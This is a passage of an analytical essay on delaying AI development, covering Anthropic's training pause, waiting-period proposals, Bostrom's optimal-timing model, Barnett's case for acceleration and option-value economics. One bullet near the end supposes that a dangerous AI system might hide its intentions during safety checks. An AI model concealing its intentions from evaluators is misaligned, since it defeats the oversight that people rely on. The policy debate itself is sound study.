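A delay's nominal length is how long an activity stops, and its effective length is how much later the results arrive. For example, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland reports a median estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

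The difference is so large because research continues when training stops. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, with the help of the models they already have. A *waiting period* instead delays the use of a new model for that research. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make all the leading companies wait 60 to 90 days.

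In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones. Full automation of AI research means that AI matches the best human researchers in the field.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
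|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | No separate estimate |

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than itself because it applies again to each new model, and slower research on one model postpones the next. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models once AI research takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of less than half that, explaining that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

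These estimates all depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so their broad agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also assumes, generously by his own account, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The exact numbers may well be wrong, but it is hard to see how a six-week gap in one kind of training could delay everything by six weeks while the rest of the research continued.

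The effective delay could also be smaller than the model's estimate. In a comment on Krym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. On the other hand, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. That might slow its progress more than the postponed training does, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the training.

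In the passage Krym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost to Anthropic, but both sides of the wider debate should use the effective delay. If the true figure is two and a half days, a critic who objects that patients will wait six weeks longer for cures and a supporter who counts six weeks of extra safety both overstate the delay about seventeenfold.

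However, the safety benefit depends on what people do with the time as well as on how late the danger arrives. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make the next model harder to steal, the protection is worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would. A short training delay therefore looks better than a fixed value per year of delay would suggest, because patients lose very little from it.

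The gap between nominal and effective delay also affects what advocates of slowing down can promise. Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't gain that much time. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver needs to stop. He had thought that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

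Proposals of this size may be anchored to the current pace, much as the students who managed a drought adjusted the old water allocation but were still influenced by it. To check for this, one can ask how long a wait each person would choose if no company had yet set a pace.

### Grace's case for slowing down, and for doing it soon

Grace (2022) writes that people who worried about AI used to reject slowing it down as hopeless. She thought they were applying a double standard, because they had spent about a decade and a half on the extraordinarily difficult task of designing a safe godlike machine, yet dismissed slowing down because it would require coordinating many people. She also suspected that asking for slower progress feels like interfering with someone else's project, and so seems to need more justification than working on one's own. In effect, she was objecting that people treated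 the current trajectory as the default.

Her main evidence is that the world often holds back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, even though these might make them more competitive, and they have held back largely without any agreement between them. She adds that coordination needn't involve a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would do them no good. Similarly, if everyone understood that a certain kind of AI would ruin its makers, nobody would have an incentive to build it.

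The list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it doesn't show that restraint is usually wise, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. One of her examples is vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Most of her examples are also technologies whose benefits were uncertain or spread thinly. If AI gives an immediate military or commercial advantage, governments may find it harder to give up than cloning.

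Grace considers several objections to delay. Careful developers might slow down while reckless ones carry on. Safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system appears, in which case an early delay wastes time. Advanced AI might also protect us from other disasters. And some people think delay is futile because it can't last forever. Grace answers this last objection by saying that effects come in finite sizes, so a delay isn't worthless just because it is temporary. She is right, but the benefits are finite too, and the 2-to-3-day estimate is small.

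More recently, Grace has argued against people who want to pause AI eventually but not yet. They say that a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with, that the public will tolerate only so much pausing, and that today's models aren't dangerous. She replies that nobody can stop the industry at a precise moment, so people who wait for the last safe point will probably miss it. She also argues that a first pause would make a second easier, because people would have built the machinery for pausing and seen that it works. She adds that by the time everyone is sure the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start.

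Her second argument is the least certain. Practice helps if people think the first attempt went well. If a pause cost a lot and no danger appeared, or if it let a rival country catch up, voters might refuse the next one, much as some people came out of the Covid lockdowns determined never to accept another. Lifland accounts for the risk of a rival catching up in his version of an early pause. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as slowly as America could without losing.

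Swapping the default helps test the argument that it is too early to pause. Suppose a pause is already in force, with monitoring in place and China taking part. Would someone who wants to pause later lift it today, so as to have better models for a second pause in two years? If she would, her objection is about timing. If she would keep the pause, her objection to starting one now must be that it is hard to establish, and it may be no easier in two years.

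## Comparing the costs of waiting with the risks of going ahead

The commenters on LessWrong gave very different estimates of the harm from a year's delay, partly because some counted only people alive today and others counted everyone who might ever live. A more systematic approach is to compare waiting and going ahead from the same date and in the same unit, either expected lives or expected years of life, so that neither option is favored for being the default. Bostrom has made this comparison twice, using different units, and reached different answers.

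### Lives that never begin

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, despite this apparent case for going as fast as possible. Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year would be equally good. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it. An existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth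 of a percentage point. The lowest figure in the LessWrong exchange was 20,000 times higher.

A pause can still be a bad idea. A permanent ban that kept people from ever settling space would also be an existential catastrophe by this definition. If a pause lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2 percent chance of turning into such a ban, it would do more harm than good.

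The argument also includes people who don't exist yet, and Bostrom considered what follows if we leave them out. If nobody alive today could live to see space settled, each of us would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a harm he put in the same range as those from poverty and disease. If some of us could live that long, we would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper works out an option that Bostrom had described 23 years earlier, though Haggstrom finds the paper very uncharacteristic of him.

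### Now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures everything in years of life for people who are already alive. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

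(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent is only the risk at which launching now and never launching give the same life expectancy. Bostrom told critics he hadn't meant to show that such a risk was acceptable. Launching later could be better than either option, just as a patient who will die without surgery should still postpone it if a much better surgeon is about to arrive.

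### How long to wait

Most of the paper is therefore about when to launch. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. We can simplify his model by ignoring the years people live while they wait, which are few compared with 1,400. Each person then wants only the best chance of being alive for a successful launch. Let *m* be the annual death rate, *p* the risk of launching today, and *g* the proportional rate at which that risk falls.

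- Waiting slightly longer costs *m*(1 − *p*), because dying beforehand makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded.
- It gains *gp*, the amount by which the risk falls.
- The cost and the gain are equal when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *g*), so it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to that level.

Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If *g* is 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk falls to 2.5/12.5, or 20 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes ln(50/20)/0.10, or about nine years.

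| Years of waiting | Still alive | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 61% |
| 9 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 15 | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| 20 | 61% | 7% | 57% |
| 40 | 37% | 1% | 36% |

The last column hardly changes near its peak. Waiting 5 years is about as good as waiting 15, so people who agree on these figures have little reason to argue over the exact date.

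Slow safety progress doesn't necessarily justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is best not to wait at all if the risk falls by 2.5 percent a year or less, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the added safety. The best wait is about eight years if the risk falls at 5 percent a year, and three years if it falls at 100 percent, because the safety work is soon done. No constant rate justifies waiting much more than nine years. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his full model, where long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

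However, 2.5 percent is too high a death rate for the near future. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people are equally likely to die at every age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Under the rule, people would wait at that rate until the risk was 7 percent, which takes almost 20 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is somewhere between 9 and 20 years. This correction changes the result more than most of the paper's refinements do.

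### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements. People may care less about years that are further away, which he represents with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. And people may be reluctant to gamble with their lives. He represents this reluctance with a typical value from health economics, which makes a life twice as long about 1.7 times as valuable. Such a person would refuse a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death.

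His formulas give the following results for the same case, with the 2.5 percent death rate. The first row has no discounting, and each later row keeps all the other assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a 50 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Later years count less, by 3 percent a year | 16% | 11.6 years |
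| Life after the launch is twice as good | 26% | 6.7 years |
| People are cautious about gambling with their lives | 21% | 8.5 years |

None of these alters the wait by more than a few years. Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between going ahead now and never doing so. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, and the 40 we already have are worth about 18. If life afterwards is longer but no better, discounting therefore lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent.

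Haggstrom thinks ordinary people are far more cautious than this. He imagines asking them what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and he expects them to find even 1 percent outlandish, though he hasn't done a survey. Someone who already expects another 40 years would gain more than 900 extra ones. If she refuses a 1 percent risk of death to get them, she values all the extra years together at no more than about a hundredth of what she values the 40. Either she thinks a life can be long enough, or she cares about something besides how long she lives.

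Bostrom calls the first idea the "full cup" view, which holds that living much past 70 adds little. He suspects it seems plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of their next year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it is little evidence of how anyone would value living past 1,000.

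### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He supposes that progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slow.

The simplified rule shows why Bostrom recommends a short pause at that stage. If the risk halves every three months, *g* is about 277 percent a year, and it is worth waiting until the risk is below 1 percent. Once *g* drops back to 10 percent, the threshold rises to 20 percent. It is therefore best to wait until the burst ends and then launch, provided the risk is below 20 percent by then. It can even make sense to develop the system faster to reach the burst sooner, and Bostrom summarises the combined advice as "swift to harbor, slow to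 berth". In one of his scenarios, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

This depends heavily on the burst, which is a guess. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The company faces two kinds of danger. One comes from having a powerful model in use and accumulates every month. The other comes from building a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down adds to the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, so it makes people safer only if the company uses the extra time well for safety research.

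Gan's main scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the company first put all its computing power into safety and then caught up on development, the risk would fall to 8 percent, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value of the first five. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, which leaves the contestable judgement of how to weigh them to whoever chooses the policy.

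Bostrom also warns that real pauses can go wrong. A pause might exempt military projects, for example, and so push AI work out of civilian hands. He would rather the leading company pause and use up its own head start, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, whereas a global prohibition could become permanent. In the nine-year example, waiting raises a person's chance of seeing a successful launch from 50 to 64 percent, so the wait is worthwhile unless it has more than about a 21 percent chance of becoming permanent. A much smaller chance of permanence would cancel the benefit of a pause that improves safety only slightly.

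### Medical gains and later disasters

The 40-year figure in the comparison depends on medicine not improving much without superintelligence. If ordinary research halved the death rate, the threshold in the simplified rule would drop from 20 to 11 percent and the wait would grow from 9 to 15 years. Bostrom accepts this point. He says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

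One reader of the forum version complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it could change the timing considerably. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The complaint is fair, because if there were an even chance of halving the death rate soon, many people who would otherwise launch in nine years should wait to see whether it happened.

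In the simplified model, the best launch date stays the same even if cures take years to reach everyone. If treatments arrived ten years after the launch, some people would die in the meantime, but the same proportion would die whether the launch came sooner or later.

A bigger problem is that the model counts benefits over 1,400 years but includes the risk of disaster only on the first day. Suppose a successful launch left a 0.5 percent chance each year of a later catastrophe, such as a war fought with the new technology. Life expectancy would then be 175 years instead of 1,400, and launching now would be better than never launching only if the first-day risk were below 77 percent, rather than 97 percent.

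The model also has no outcome worse than death, although anyone who counts centuries of possible benefits should also count centuries of possible harms. A commenter on the forum version feared that people who controlled a superintelligence would hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 years of health would be good, the chance of success would have to exceed the chance of servitude for a launch to be worthwhile.

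### Whose survival counts

For an individual, *m* in the timing rule is the yearly chance of dying. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, it is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI falls at 10 percent a year, it would be best to wait until the AI risk is about 1 percent, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two kinds of risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warns that larger gambles would be rational for selfish people.

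The nine-year and 39-year answers come from the same formula and could rest on the same forecasts about AI. Even a limited concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long to wait. One reader modified Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the simplified version, a person willing to give up a tenth of her chance of seeing a successful launch would wait 19 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be about 7 percent instead of 20. Such a small sacrifice allows a much safer launch because her chance of seeing a success changes slowly around its peak.

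Bostrom told his critics that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered. He said he had planned a second analysis that counted future generations but set it aside because of length. This infuriates Haggstrom, who says it lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then deny recommending it. Haggstrom also says researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first.

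Bostrom states the restriction openly in the paper's subtitle and abstract. But the comparison with surgery and the advice about harbours are memorable, and people will repeat them without the restriction. The surgery comparison works badly without it, because one patient's death doesn't prevent other people's grandchildren from being born.

Haggstrom also objects that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks these wishes roughly cancel, since an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's. That seems reasonable for concern about people who are alive now, but many of them also want humanity to continue after they die. A model meant to serve existing people should include that preference.

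How much governments care about future people is disputed. A critic on the forum pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on people alive today and leave debts to later generations. Both points are right. Governments give the future some weight, but they don't treat all possible future people as equal to the living.

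### Barnett's case for going faster

Barnett thinks benefits to living people should usually come first. In his view, a pause would gravely harm billions of them by delaying cures. He rejects the argument of *Astronomical Waste* because it includes so many potential people that the living count for almost nothing.

Barnett also argues that the astronomical argument doesn't fit AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but AIs that replaced us could settle it. If their lives were as valuable as ours, most of the future's value would survive. He therefore suspects that many supporters of delay care about the human species as such, though they present their case as impartial concern for well-being. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an EA Forum post, makes a similar comparison with hunter-gatherers, who could have seen the arrival of farming as the end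 of the world.

When a commenter objected that Barnett had no evidence that a civilisation of AIs would be as valuable as ours, he answered that there was no evidence that it would be less valuable either, so we should suspend judgement. But it is hard to stay neutral when the numbers are so large. If we expect a future run by AIs to be worth even 1 percent less than a human one, we should accept an enormous delay to avoid it, and if we expect it to be worth 1 percent more, we should hurry to let AIs replace us. Barnett can escape both conclusions by giving priority to the living, which is the most important part of his case. This view isn't selfish, though some of Bostrom's critics suggest it is, because someone who holds it may sacrifice a great deal for other living people.

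Barnett acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Under the timing rule, waiting is worthwhile only if *g* is above *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *m* is the death rate and *p* is the risk. If the risk is 4 percent, roughly his own estimate, *g* must be more than 24 times the death rate.

| Death rate used | How fast safety work must cut the risk for waiting to pay |
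|---|---|
| 2.5 percent, from Bostrom's model | 60 percent a year |
| 0.75 percent, from current deaths | 18 percent a year |

Greenblatt thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk by a half or a third, so the risk would fall at a rate of about 35 or 20 percent a year. On those estimates, a pause isn't justified at Bostrom's death rate, but it is just about justified at the current one, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Barnett expects a pause to reduce the risk much less, so he would still oppose it.

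How much people alive today would lose from a pause also depends on what it stops. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. A commenter replied that if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise above 5 percent a year as people adapted existing systems to robotics and other uses. The author doubted this, partly because limits on chips would slow robotics too. If the commenter is even partly right, people would lose much less from a one-year pause than from a one-year delay to all future progress.

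### Who gains and who dies

The best launch date for an individual can differ greatly from the average. Someone with 10 years left to live has a yearly death rate of about 10 percent, so under the simplified rule she should launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent. Someone with 60 years left should wait more than 12 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

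That assumes the worst off would receive the treatments. Suppose instead that only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest got their usual 40. Average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and a launch would raise the overall average at any risk below 77 percent. But nine in ten people would be taking the risk without gaining any extra years.

The sharpest version of this objection came from footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that the now-or-never model then treats two very different launches as equal. One has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest very long lives. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about future generations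 should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

Bostrom replied that his simplest model leaves out how outcomes are distributed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. The reader answered that the problem also affects the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk is about 32 percent.

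The reply's point about inequality is good, since it gives a reason to prefer a shared gamble to a certain massacre. Its point about killing creates a difficulty for Bostrom. If killing is worse than letting people die, that may count against launching a dangerous AI as well as against the lottery, because somebody has to launch it. Describing the launch as allowing progress to continue makes the current trajectory the default again, which his comparison was supposed to avoid.

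Consent raises a similar difficulty, because estimating how much life expectancy people would gain doesn't establish that they agree to the risk. Haggstrom suggests that a defender of the paper could say that people are confused about what they want and would choose an early launch if they thought clearly. He accepts some paternalism, but not a version that exposes everyone to a 95 percent risk of death for the sake of longer lives.

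### What a common baseline can settle

Comparing both options from the same date rules out some arguments for pausing and some for speed. Supporters of a pause can't treat waiting as safe, because people die during it. But not all of those deaths are reasons to launch now, because launching later may give most people a better chance of surviving. The answer at every stage also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and evidence could narrow the disagreement about that.

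Two people could accept the same forecasts, give no weight to the default, and still disagree about how long to wait. One might wait 9 years because they count only the living, and the other 39 because they care about humanity's survival. A third could accept either calculation and still think that nobody may launch the technology without asking others first. None of the three is biased towards the status quo, because none of their answers depends on which option is already in place.

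## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

Someone who cares only about consequences, and gives the default no weight, may still treat two options differently when she can undo only one of them, because she can switch if that one goes badly. The models of when to launch a superintelligence mostly left this out. They assumed that people already know how dangerous a launch is and how fast the danger falls, but in practice people often wait in order to find out.

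In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the value of waiting to learn before making an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored, when the value of preserving it was still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Both analyses showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she doesn't mind taking risks. She ignores *option value*, the extra value of keeping later choices open until more is known.

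### One technology over two periods

Suppose a technology has a 0.7 probability of being good and yielding +10 in each of two periods, and a 0.3 probability of being harmful and yielding −20 in each. Its expected yield is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period, so deploying it now is worth 2 if nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

Now suppose that a period of study would reveal whether the technology is good. A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second, she deploys the technology only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation that compares deploying now (worth 2) only with never deploying (worth 0) would favor deploying now, even though waiting is worth more.

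If she can withdraw the technology and using it reveals the answer, deploying now is worth 1 in the first period and 7 in the second, for a total of 8. But if she learns nothing by waiting, she faces the same gamble later with only one period left, so waiting is worth 1.

| Can she withdraw it? | How does she learn whether it is harmful? | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | By studying it, without using it | 2 | 7 |
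| No | She doesn't learn in time | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | By studying it or by using it | 8 | 7 |
| Yes | Only by using it | 8 | 1 |

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two advantages of waiting. The chance to deploy later is worth 1 even if the planner learns nothing. Learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 7, and economists call this difference of 6 the *quasi-option value*. The planner should deploy irreversibly only if doing so is worth more than 7, the sum of the two advantages. The OECD points out that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

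Irreversibility doesn't always make waiting better, either. With these yields, irreversible deployment beats waiting whenever the technology is more than 80 percent likely to be good. Below about 67 percent, its expected yield is negative, so the planner wouldn't deploy it even without considering option value. Option value therefore changes the decision only between about 67 and 80 percent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never meant to forbid irreversible actions. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and the planner weighs them against the costs as usual.

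Many real cases fall between the rows of the table. If withdrawal might turn out to be impossible, deploying now is worth 8 minus 6 times the probability that it will, so waiting is better once that probability exceeds one in six. If withdrawal is certainly impossible, waiting is better as long as study has more than a one-in-six chance of revealing the answer. So a planner who is unsure whether withdrawal will be possible, or whether study will reveal the answer, can still have a good reason to wait.

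Option value arises because some decisions remove choices people would otherwise have later. The word "irreversible" can obscure this because, as Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility*, any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time moves only forwards. Deaths during a pause and deaths caused by a harmful technology are both permanent, but the example already counts such losses in each period's yield.

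### A case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that can spread through an economy one industry at a time. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may have disastrous uses that come to light at some unknown date. By then, some industries will be unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

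In their numerical illustration, the chance that a disaster will happen starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology then can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

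Two assumptions lead to the surprising conclusion that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. The first is that a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. The second is a discount rate of 4 percent a year. At that rate, benefits that grow by 3.8 percent a year are worth nearly as much in the distant future as they are today, so missing the early decades matters little. In the same analysis, faster growth favours faster adoption when the possible damages are smaller than the benefits.

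The people in this economy never die, so the illustration understates how much long delays would harm people alive today. At the current death rate of about 0.75 percent a year, roughly a quarter of the world's population would die within 40 years, and the true share would be higher because the population is aging. Someone who gives extra weight to people alive today should therefore want faster adoption than the optimal pace in this illustration.

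Applying Acemoglu and Lensman's rule to their own figures also shows that no industry should use the technology for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or the first 9 in the faster one. Yet in their model people keep learning during those years whether the technology is dangerous, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the pace of learning doesn't depend on use. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible when a few industries are using a technology, but much less so when none are. They acknowledge that early use could teach people something, and that this might justify experiments in a few industries.

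### When only use reveals the harm

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished learning that requires some development from learning that doesn't. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anybody clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind was more common in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about what people would lose through development.

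In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) thinks AI may be more like the oil example. In his main model, a regulator can discover that AI is harmful only from its use, and the chance of discovering this in the first period rises in proportion to adoption. He compares this with "lab learning", in which regulators learn without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with having no chance to learn. An optimist would adopt AI on present information, and a pessimist wouldn't.

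| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist unless the risk is too high |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The first row partly reverses the usual case for precaution. With the yields from the two-period example and a 40 percent chance that the technology is harmful, its expected yield is −2 a period, so a planner who can't learn would never deploy it. But if full use reveals whether it is harmful and she can withdraw it, she expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 6 in the second. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50 percent.

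If nobody can withdraw the technology, the reversal is only partial. Under Gans's assumptions, the best choice at the original 30 percent chance of harm is to deploy at about 58 percent of full scale in the first period. That is worth about 3, compared with 2 for deploying fully and 1 for waiting. At a 35 percent chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would never deploy, but one who learns through use should start at about 46 percent.

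As Fisher and Hanemann emphasised, these results depend on how much use is needed to learn about a technology. Suppose that an irreversible trial at a tenth of full scale would show whether the technology is harmful. The planner would gain an average of 0.1 in the first period and 7 in the second, minus 0.6 for the chance of being stuck with a small harmful deployment. The total is 6.5, nearly as much as the value of waiting when study alone reveals the answer. So even if people can discover harms only through use, a small trial may be better than a full launch.

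Gans gives good reasons to doubt that laboratories can detect every harm. Regulators can test drugs and building materials in advance because these behave much the same in ordinary use as in tests. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions have adopted it. But Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people could notice and respond to. His argument is much weaker for a superintelligence that might kill everyone, because if the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe, there is no second period in which to apply the lesson.

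How much a company can learn during a pause also depends on what the pause stops. A company that withholds a finished model from the public learns nothing from public use of it, while one that stops training new models can still learn from the ones already in use. Those models may not reveal dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

### Can people undo a delay?

So far waiting has counted as reversible, since the planner can always deploy later. But governments may not lift a pause when they should. Let *q* be the chance that a pause on a good technology never ends. In the first row of the two-period table, waiting is then worth 7(1 − *q*), while irreversible deployment is worth 2. Waiting is better if *q* is less than 5/7, about 71 percent.

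That threshold is high because the example makes learning very valuable, and it falls quickly as the technology looks safer.

| Chance that the technology is good | Waiting is better unless the chance of never lifting the pause exceeds |
|---|---|
| 70 percent | 71 percent |
| 75 percent | 33 percent |
| 79 percent | 6 percent |

A pause counts towards *q* only if it continues after study has produced favourable findings about the technology. If study shows that the technology is harmful, a permanent ban is the right response, and a planner who waited to keep that option open has achieved her aim.

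*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early, but a policy to reduce it requires spending that can't be recovered, which favours waiting to see whether the policy is needed. In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average. Adopting it now is better than never adopting it, but waiting ten years for more information is better still, by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears half as fast, adopting the policy immediately is better than waiting, by $162 million. A pause on AI could likewise cause irreversible losses, such as the break-up of research teams, so its supporters can't assume that only deployment is irreversible.

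### Barnett's argument and nuclear power

Barnett's worry that a temporary AI pause would become permanent is an argument that *q* is high. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. This range isn't an estimate of *q*, because it includes restrictions that start out as bans and ones that end after, say, 15 years. But he also expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, for three reasons.

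- Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, because a dangerous one might hide its intentions. If governments require proof before they lift a pause, they may wait for decades.
- Chips keep improving during a pause. The longer it lasts, the bigger the jump in capability when it ends, and the more frightening it becomes to end it.
- People who want to keep the pause for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, may take it over. Some may simply have got used to it.

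The last reason includes status quo bias, which favors keeping a pause once it is in force. The first reason is the strongest, but it depends on how governments write the condition for ending the pause. The second supports lifting a pause gradually, although Barnett fears that governments would move very slowly or start another pause.

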